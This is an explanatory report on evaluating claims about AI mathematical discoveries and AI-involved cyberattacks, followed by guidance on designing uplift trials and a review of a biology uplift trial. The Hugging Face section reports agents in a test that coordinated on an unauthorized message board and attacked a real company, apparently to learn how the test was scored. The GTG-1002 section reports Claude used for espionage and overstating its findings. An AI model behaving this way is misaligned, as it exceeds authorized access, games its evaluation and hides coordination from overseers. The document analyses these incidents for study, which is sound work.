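In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. But Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post. According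 to The Decoder, "open" on Bloom's site means only that he does not know of a solution.

Checking the proofs would not have exposed this mistake, because the claim would be wrong even if every published solution were correct. A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately described the same work as "locating previously published solutions" to ten problems. This was useful, since mathematicians had spent time on problems that others had already solved. It shows that the model is good at searching the literature, which is a different ability from proving new theorems.

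OpenAI handled a later claim more carefully. When it announced in May 2026 that a model had solved an 80-year-old problem, it also published remarks by outside mathematicians. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Bloom was one of them.

### Gemini's attempts at 700 problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. The agent uses Google's Gemini model to write, check and revise solutions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the failures as well as the successes.

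Aletheia returned 212 answers that its checking component marked as potentially correct. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend and that was often trivial. Only 13 solved the intended problem, and the team found a solution in the existing literature for eight of those.

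That left five new solutions. The team had once counted nine, but the number fell as its members and outside experts found earlier work. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, published soon afterwards, reduced the count to four, or about 0.6% of the 700 problems. The true number of correct answers may be somewhat higher, because most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the relevant fields and had to work quickly. But the number of new solutions could still fall. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty and think people may well have found all of these solutions years ago without considering them worth publishing.

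Searching for earlier work took longer than any other step. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered one problem, though its authors seem not to have known they were answering Erdős. Another problem was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a case that did not involve an AI discovery, an example published in 1947 disproved a conjecture decades before Erdős posed it. Searching for Erdős's name would find none of these. An investigator has to search for the statement's mathematical content and the main steps of the proof, then ask specialists whether they recognize either.

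The team also read Aletheia's logs for the solutions that turned out to exist already and found no sign of copying. Aletheia could still have reproduced solutions from its training data without credit, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

Google DeepMind has an interest in the result, and its staff led the work. But the published figures are unflattering, and the team planned to release the unedited outputs so others could check them. Its experts judged that none of the new solutions was enough for a research paper on its own.

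### Levels of autonomy and significance

Feng and colleagues propose grading AI-assisted mathematics separately for autonomy and mathematical significance. On the autonomy scale, level H means that people produced the core of the mathematics, level C that people and AI both made essential contributions, and level A that AI produced the core without essential human intervention. If a conversation with a model merely inspires a mathematician to have the key idea, the result is still level H. The significance scale runs from 0 to 4.

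| Significance | Meaning | Google DeepMind's own results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suitable for a student contest or exercise | Three Erdős problems (A) |
| 1 | New, but too minor for a research paper | One Erdős problem (A) |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable research journal | One paper at A, two at C, two at H |
| 3 | Worthy of one of the top five general journals | None |
| 4 | A breakthrough of generational importance | None |

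Using two scales prevents the common mistake of confusing a system's autonomy with the importance of its result, since a system can solve a trivial problem with complete autonomy. Level 2 is deliberately broad and covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, so a paper at A2 doesn't show that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians.

Feng and colleagues also suggest publishing a "human-AI interaction card", which lists who did what in order, with links to the original instructions and outputs. According to the card for their A2 paper, a person asked Aletheia to calculate certain constants in three related cases, and it returned a fully correct solution each time. The card for one of the C2 papers records that Aletheia outlined a proof with the crucial ideas, and two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some parts.

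The letter A still leaves out important information. A result can earn an A even if a person chose the problem, and the A2 paper's questions came from earlier work by Tony Feng, one of the leaders of the Aletheia project. The grade also doesn't show how many attempts failed. The A2 paper grew out of a wider test in which Aletheia made no progress by itself on most problems. A grade should therefore come with a count of attempts, which FrontierMath Erdős provides by fixing its problems in advance.

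Outsiders can't grade a result if the developer doesn't disclose how people helped produce it. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not yet published. OpenAI claimed that six of its answers were "highly likely" to be correct. Experts soon found a flaw in one. Feng and colleagues understand that experts regard the other five as correct. OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided the model but did not disclose how, so outsiders can't tell whether those five belong at level A, C or H.

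For other sciences, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a single scale from 0 to 5. At level 1 a system performs one limited task, such as analyzing data. At level 3 it chooses and runs experiments to answer a question people have set, and at level 5 it identifies important problems by itself. The scale measures only how much people intervene, so novelty must be judged separately.

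### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results, including claims about several famous problems. Quanta Magazine reports that many mathematicians already saw results from earlier in 2026 as a fundamental change in what AI can do. It quotes Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying that the models are "changing dramatically" how mathematicians work. The size of the release made all five parts of an investigation harder.

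A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. Nobody had carefully checked most of the manuscripts, so the 0.4% withdrawn is not a reliable estimate of the error rate. A random sample would give a better one. If experts examined 60 randomly chosen manuscripts and found no serious errors, the rule of three would put the rate of serious errors below about 5%.

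About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that Lean has not checked. One example is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, the proof still awaited checking in late November, and the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his own work but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

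International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each of the 372 groups corresponds to one of those problems, the claimed success rate is about 9%. This figure is rough because OpenAI chose what to include and the groups may not match the problems one to one. OpenAI released statistics on the number of attempts, but Sutherland argues that it should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Other mathematicians could then see which kinds of problem are still too hard for the model.

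It is also unclear who chose the questions. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the model. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested the model might have posed the questions itself. That would make the work more autonomous but the success rate less impressive, because a system that picks its own questions can pick ones it is able to answer.

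Nobody has yet published a systematic search for earlier work behind the 722 manuscripts, and a smaller release shows why one is needed. In August, OpenAI announced ten results by GPT-6 Astra on problems that it said had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that two of the most exciting results relied on recent ideas without properly crediting them, according to experts. One used an argument from a 2016 paper, and the other combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI corrected its announcement. The theorems were still new, but the claim that people had made no progress was false and had made the model's contribution look larger.

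The August release also lacked a count of failures. Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem and noted that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Scientific American gives $2,000 as the total for all ten. If other attempts failed, neither figure is the full cost of the discoveries.

### What a formal proof settles

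A Lean proof supports only the formal statement it proves. Two of OpenAI's claims about the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, show this.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the Lean code supports the claim that the problem is solved but is no evidence that the written proof is correct.

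The second claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. OpenAI gave a 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of physicists, who kept it private for a month before releasing it. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, says that the published assessments of the main result mostly check whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. The post objects instead to OpenAI's description of some of the material as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, because the construction lacks the Higgs field that the Standard Model requires. No proof checker could catch this kind of error, because it is in the description of the theorem.

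Lean can't settle disputes about credit either. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Resolving the dispute would require records of who had access to what, and when. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since Alpöge was working for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic by November, according to 72news.ru.

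### The enzyme dispute

A similar dispute arose in biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

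Both accounts could be accurate. "Helped discover" allows for a large human contribution, and Claude may have added something the group had missed. But if the group had already identified the system and told Claude what it was, Claude's contribution would be closer to analysis or confirmation. That would be level 1 or 2 on the scale for science in general, whereas an AI system that formed the hypothesis and planned the research itself would be at level 4.

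A search of published papers cannot settle the question if the group had not published its findings. The best evidence would be the group's laboratory notebooks and the full, dated record of its conversations with Claude. An investigator could list the steps needed for the discovery and mark where each first appears. If the central idea appears in the group's notes before it appears in Claude's output, the group deserves the credit for it. Anthropic could also give the same version of Claude the same task without the group's findings. A success would show that the model could reach the result without them, but not that it did so the first time.

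Laboratory experiments can confirm that the enzymes work as described, but they can't show who discovered them. Anthropic benefits from a discovery by its model, and the Copenhagen group benefits from recognition of its four years of work, so someone independent of both should examine the records.

### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It said the attackers targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. The most widely repeated figure was that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only four to six important decision points in each campaign.

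Anthropic based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the attackers' requests to Claude. These records can show that software was sending instructions faster than a person could type them, but not what the attackers did elsewhere, such as selecting targets, preparing their own tools or studying the stolen data. If the total leaves out any such work, the AI's share will look too high.

The percentage also depends on the unit. In a hypothetical campaign, operators spend 20 hours on work that would otherwise take people 200 hours, so the system saves 90% of the labor. If it carries out 5,000 actions while the operators give 50 instructions, it performs 99% of the actions. If the operators choose every target, it makes 0% of the targeting decisions. A useful report would include the unit and the counts.

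Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticized Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file signatures that other defenders can look for in their own systems. Without these indicators, outsiders could not confirm the attacks or compare them with the activity of known groups. Some experts also doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the model than ordinary users did. Anthropic had reasons to withhold some details, since naming victims could harm them. It said it had notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities, but it could also have let an independent investigator examine the records in confidence.

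Parts of the report go against Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes them more credible. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings, much like the agents that exaggerated their research results, and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic also corrected an early statement that the system had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

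### The Hugging Face investigation

The evidence about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is much stronger because it came from several parties. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the attacker. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published reports on it.

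METR investigated about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation and found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Someone who read only the most active agent's transcript would have missed this cooperation. With records from both the agents and the victim, investigators can match the times of an agent's actions with entries in the victim's logs, then trace an idea back through the messages to the agent that first proposed it.

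The 1,200 agents influenced each other through the message board, so the result is closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 separate observations. Although 700 of them, or 58%, joined the attack, a single agent would not necessarily have a 58% chance of joining a similar one.

METR also concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion is less certain than the number of messages, because it depends on interpreting what the agents wrote. METR's analysis was independent, but it relied on records from OpenAI's systems and so did not have independent access to the evidence. Hugging Face's disclosure partly makes up for this, because OpenAI did not control it.

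People built the test and gave the agents their task but did not authorize the attack. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, people chose the goal and the AI did much of the work. Calling both attacks "autonomous" would hide this difference.

### Grading the cases

For the two incidents, correctness means the event happened as described, and novelty means it was the first of its kind. The grades reflect the public evidence at the end of November 2026.

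| Case | Correctness | Novelty | Autonomy | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems | High: the solutions were in published papers | None | Limited to searching the literature | High: anyone could read the papers |
| Gemini's four Erdős solutions | High: experts checked them | Moderate: no earlier solution found so far | High for the proofs; people selected the correct ones | Moderate: outside experts helped, but Google DeepMind led the work |
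| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Mixed: Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | Mixed: no systematic search | Unclear: instructions unpublished | Low for most manuscripts |
| Anthropic's enzyme claim | Moderate: the Copenhagen group also describes the system | Disputed | Disputed | Low: both sides have a stake |
| GTG-1002 | Moderate: rests mainly on Anthropic's account | Unclear: little public evidence to compare | Substantial, but the 80 to 90% is uncertain | Low: no public technical evidence |
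| Hugging Face attack | High: victim and developer both reported it | Not the subject of the investigation | High for the decision to attack; people set the original task | High for the event, moderate for the motive |

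## Designing a study of what a system adds to people's work

Records of a discovery or an attack show what people and a system did together, but not what the people would have managed alone. To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have the system with similar people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading language models. The trial shows most of the choices involved in designing an uplift study.

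### The decision and the effect to be estimated

A study's design starts from the decision its result will inform. An employer deciding whether to buy a system wants to know what its staff would gain now, while a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people could do with it over several years, as they get better at using it. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, one of whom complained that people often confuse these two questions. A trial with today's users directly measures what the employer wants to know, but applying its result to the developer's question requires further assumptions.

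Next, the team writes down the effect the study will estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template that names the population, the task, the kind of access, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For the biology trial, this would read roughly: among adults with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, offering leading models in addition to the internet, rather than the internet alone, changed the share who completed three core tasks within eight weeks by X percentage points. A team that can't write this sentence before the trial, with only X left blank, hasn't finished the design.

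### Participants and the comparison group

The participants should resemble the people the decision is about. When those people are terrorists or criminals, this is impossible, so researchers recruit students or professionals, whose motives and patience differ from an attacker's. Expense can also prevent a close match. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed studied law students because practicing lawyers were too expensive. In the biology trial, 81% of the participants were undergraduates, so the result may not hold for an older, determined person who could spend a year on the work.

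The choice of comparison group determines what "uplift" means in the result.

| Comparison group | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and no internet | What does the system add to a person's own knowledge? | Few people work this way, so the effect may look unrealistically large |
| Internet without AI | What does AI add to ordinary searching? | It is hard to enforce, and fewer people work this way each year |
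| An older model | What does the new model add to what people already have? | The gain from one release may be too small to detect |

If attackers can already use an older model, it is the natural comparison for deciding whether to release a new one. But a series of these comparisons can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by two percentage points over the last one. After five releases the rate has risen by ten points, although no single comparison showed more than two. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A trial with three groups, one using the internet, one the older model and one the new model, would measure both the latest increase and the total, but it would require more participants.

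### The task and the endpoint

No trial can cover every way of doing harm or every part of a job, so researchers must choose a few tasks. A trial that finds no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on the others. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real novice would have to do. They kept other difficulties, in that they gave participants goals rather than instructions and had them pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

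The difficulty of the task matters too. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a ten-person pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Their paper, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recommends a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. If most people can already do it, the system has little room to help. But if the task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds even with AI, the trial will record too few successes to compare.

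The endpoint is the outcome that researchers name in advance as the measure of success. A study should have one main endpoint, because every additional outcome is another chance of a false positive. If a useless system is tested on five independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. In the biology trial, the main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Results on individual tasks and partial progress were secondary.

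### Assignment, training, incentives and grading

People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or enthusiastic than those who don't, and random assignment keeps these differences from systematically favoring one group. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician draw the assignments from a public source of random numbers at times registered beforehand, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals when colleagues share work and tips.

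All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment. Training only the group with access would have added a second difference between the groups. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. Incentives make people's effort more realistic, but they also give the comparison group a reason to use AI secretly.

Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they work, but graders do not need to know who had one. In the biology trial, participants submitted samples under code names, and two coordinators with no part in the grading collected them. The team mixed samples from both groups before testing. Blind grading is harder for essays or computer code, because the style may reveal that a model wrote them.

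An analysis plan registered in advance stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most favorable. Researchers can still change the plan. Hong and colleagues replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes, and lowered the passing mark on one task to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. They disclosed both changes and made them before the analysts knew who was in which group, so the team could not have chosen the changes to favor either side.

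### Being offered a system and using it

Some people who have access to a system hardly use it. In the biology trial, total use per person ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Researchers can estimate the effect of being offered the system by comparing everyone in the two groups, regardless of how much they used it. Estimating the effect of using it is also possible but takes an extra step.

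Suppose 60% of people use a system when offered it, and they are the more capable people. Without the system, they would succeed 25% of the time and everyone else 12.5%. Using it raises the users' rate to 45%. The comparison group contains both kinds of people and succeeds 20% of the time, while the group offered the system succeeds 32% of the time, so the effect of the offer is 12 percentage points. Dividing this by the share who used the system gives the effect of use among those people, 12 / 0.6 = 20 points. The division is valid only if the offer affects results solely through use and nobody in the comparison group gets the system.

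A direct comparison would overstate what the system adds. The users beat the comparison group by 25 points and the non-users in their own group by 32.5 points, but part of each gap exists because the users were more capable to begin with.

Researchers usually report the effect of offering people the system, because the offer is assigned at random while people choose whether to use the system. This effect is also more useful to an employer, who can provide a system but cannot make people use it well. The guidelines recommend it as the main result, with the effect of use as a check. For misuse, the effect of use may matter more, since an attacker who wants a model's help will presumably use it.

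Hong and colleagues based their main analysis on all 153 participants and added a second analysis of the 128 who met an attendance requirement. On one task, the difference between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level only in the second analysis. Removing people after random assignment can make the groups less alike, so the analysis of all participants deserves more weight.

### How many people a trial needs

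Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group and 860 in all. The size of the gap matters most because the formula squares it. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% requires about 80 people per group.

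Few uplift studies are large enough to detect a rise in success rate from 5% to 10%. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A study that splits 110 people into two equal groups has 80% power only if the system raises the success rate from 5% to about 23%.

The calculation also depends on guessing the success rates correctly. Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the comparison group and 40.4% of the group with models to reach the main endpoint. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power in a test that looked only for improvement. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. They estimate that, at the comparison group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

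A null result from a small trial does not show that a system gives no uplift. Suppose 4 of 75 people succeed in each group. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval extends about eight percentage points either way, so the system might have raised the success rate from 5% to 13%. With 430 people per group and the same rates, the interval would extend only about three points. To argue that a system gives no important uplift, researchers should say beforehand how large a rise would matter, then show that the whole interval lies below it.

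### Difficulties special to AI

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on studies in biology, computer security, medicine and other fields. Four of the problems the interviewees described are much worse in studies of AI than in studies of a drug or a teaching method.

**The model can change during the study.** Developers update models and safety filters, often without announcing it. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name hadn't changed, and the interviewee's team could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone with access receives an update at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the trial measures a changing product rather than one model. This happened in the biology trial, where participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Only the developer can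 guarantee a fixed version for the length of the study, but researchers can at least record which version each person used.

**The comparison group can get AI elsewhere.** Patients in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug, but anyone can open a chatbot at home, and search engines put AI summaries above their results. This makes the groups more alike, so the study understates uplift. If a quarter of the comparison group gets the full benefit, the measured effect shrinks by a quarter, and the trial needs nearly 80% more people to detect it. Practitioners suggest supplying restricted laptops, blocking websites, monitoring use, keeping the groups apart, and letting participants admit at the end, without penalty, that they broke the rules. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries and chatbots on the devices and the network. In their exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison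 group reported occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Blocking doesn't help with people who decline to work without AI, a growing problem in studies of programmers.

**Skill with AI varies and grows.** One interviewee expected a complete beginner to show little uplift at first, but much more after six months of practice. Practitioners deal with this by testing participants' skill at recruitment, balancing it between the groups, giving everyone introductory training, or adjusting for it in the analysis. However, a trained group no longer represents people who have had no training, and four hours of practice is far less than a motivated attacker could get.

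**Results quickly become outdated.** Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in days, but a new uplift study needs new participants. The biology trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Practitioners propose shared libraries of tasks and standard comparison groups, so that later studies can at least be compared with earlier ones. Another proposal is to study staged product releases. If a company gives a tool to some offices before others for reasons unrelated to their staff, researchers can compare the offices at little extra cost.

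The practitioners suggested these remedies, but the interviews do not show how well they work. Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company. RAND published the study, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, in its working paper series, whose papers may not have been peer reviewed.

### The guidelines that change most designs

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Many describe good practice for any trial, such as registering the plan and naming one main outcome. Several others would change the design of most uplift studies:

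- Require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for a new claim about AI's effects. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would then take about 730 people per group.
- Plan separately for comparisons between kinds of people. Testing whether novices gain more than experts takes roughly four times as many participants as testing for an overall effect.
- Give the comparison group the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that a better screen layout does not count as uplift.
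- Measure skill at the task and skill with AI before assignment, and balance both between the groups.
- Record use objectively, for example from activity logs, instead of relying on what people remember.
- Collect interviews, chat logs or screen recordings to find out why the system helped or failed to help.

The stricter p-value threshold is the most debatable of these. The guidelines justify it by the risk that false positives will set bad precedents in a young field. That reasoning suits a company's claim that its product makes workers faster. In a study of dangerous uses, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and the stricter threshold makes it more likely. A trial with 430 people per group would detect a rise from 5% to 10% only about half the time, compared with 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. A safety study could reasonably keep the 5% level, or check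 whether the confidence interval includes a dangerous amount of uplift.

The guidelines also take a lot of resources to follow in full. According to their text, a lighter version would be inadequate because strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another, and nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

### Whether description should come before statistical power

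Romero-Severson and colleagues reject much of this approach. They argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They would rather divide a task into segments, record the mistakes people make in each, and observe closely how people use the system. They say regulators and developers need to know how AI changes what people do, and do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

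Their pilot study gives some support to this view. Ten laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience tried to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce a protein. Five had only the internet, and five had the internet and ChatGPT o1. Splitting the work into three days showed that most failures came from the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria and trigger production. In earlier sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. A few clear observations are enough to establish that this problem exists, and it suggests that models could refuse to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment as a possible safeguard.

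The pilot is much less informative about the size of the uplift. On the first attempt, one of the five people with the internet and three of the five with ChatGPT finished all three days. If the system made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 52% of the time. With five people per group, only a gap of four or more could reach significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and no result could reach it at the 0.5% level.

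The size of the gap also depends on what counts as success. In the pilot's results table, three people in the internet group and four in the ChatGPT group had finished the work after two attempts. The laboratory confirmed the protein for two and three of them, respectively. A reader could therefore report a gap of 40 percentage points or 20 from the same ten people. Choosing one endpoint in advance prevents this and is useful even in a study too small for statistical tests.

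Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so that everyone could attempt as much of the task as possible. This produced more observations of the later stages, but some successes depended on expert help as well as on the internet or ChatGPT. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves warn against treating the internet group's success as a true measure of the task's difficulty.

The argument from human variety is unconvincing, because large random groups are the usual way to deal with differences between people. The more people differ, the more likely a group of five is to be unrepresentative. The proposed rule for choosing a sample size is also weak. It sets the size of the group with AI at one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a recent failure, so a 1% chance means 100 people. The rule is meant to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but an attacker's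 persistence does not determine how often the system helps. Even if the two figures were equal, a group of 100 would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one case of uplift.

Some decisions require a yes-or-no answer. A developer that has promised safeguards once a model reaches a threshold has to decide whether the model has reached it, and a description of how people used the model does not establish how much it helped them.

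A trial can collect detailed descriptions without giving up statistical power. Hong and colleagues kept chat logs and search histories for their 153 participants and tracked how far each person got through 22 steps, which is more informative than recording only a pass or a fail. Close observation is most valuable in the pilot stage, when researchers are still choosing the task and finding out where people get stuck. Unless a pilot is fairly large, it is a poor basis for predicting success rates. Hong and colleagues overestimated theirs, and they recommend larger pilots or longer trials.

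## What trials in biology have found

The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial by Hong and colleagues, the largest published test of whether language models help beginners with physical laboratory work. Of the 77 novices with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had forecast that 27% would do so with AI and 12% without. The models ran without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, so the classifiers do not explain the result.

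### What each figure supports

The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The forecasters' ratio of 2.25 (27% divided by 12%) also lies inside the interval, so the trial does not show that AI made no difference.

The trial is better evidence about how often novices succeed. Four of 77 people succeeded, which gives a Wilson interval of 2% to 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. Novices with mid-2025 models rarely completed this work in eight weeks, regardless of how much the models helped.

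Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture: keeping cells alive and growing (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning: joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
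| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The largest gap was in cell culture, with a p-value of 0.059. The test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only improvement, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. With so many outcomes to compare, these results suggest a benefit but don't establish one.

The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has passed the first five. A few extra people who get started can therefore put their group ahead at every later step. A statistical model that treats each person's furthest step as a single result gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

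The estimate of about 1.4 comes from an analysis that Hong and colleagues added after seeing how few people had finished. They fitted one model to all five tasks, so that the estimate for each task drew partly on the others, and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate for a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. If 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that 14% would complete it with AI, with an interval of 7% to 26%.

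These figures make a modest benefit more likely than not and a tripling unlikely. They depend on treating five quite different tasks as examples of one kind, and they deserve less weight than the registered analysis. The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the core sequence only by coincidence.

The model's estimate is that AI multiplies the chance of finishing the core sequence by 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for the three tasks would overstate the effect as nearly a tripling, because success at one task is closely linked to success at the others. The internet group's three core success rates multiply to about 1%, but 6.6% of the group finished all three tasks, partly because participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production.

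### Wrong advice in the cloning task

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. It focuses on the cloning task, the only one in which the AI group did slightly worse. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer.

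Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original coding counted 56 of these as having chosen correctly because their requests included the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks for what each person used in their last attempt and found that 27 had used the wrong pieces and another 4 had combined the right pieces with the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 had an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

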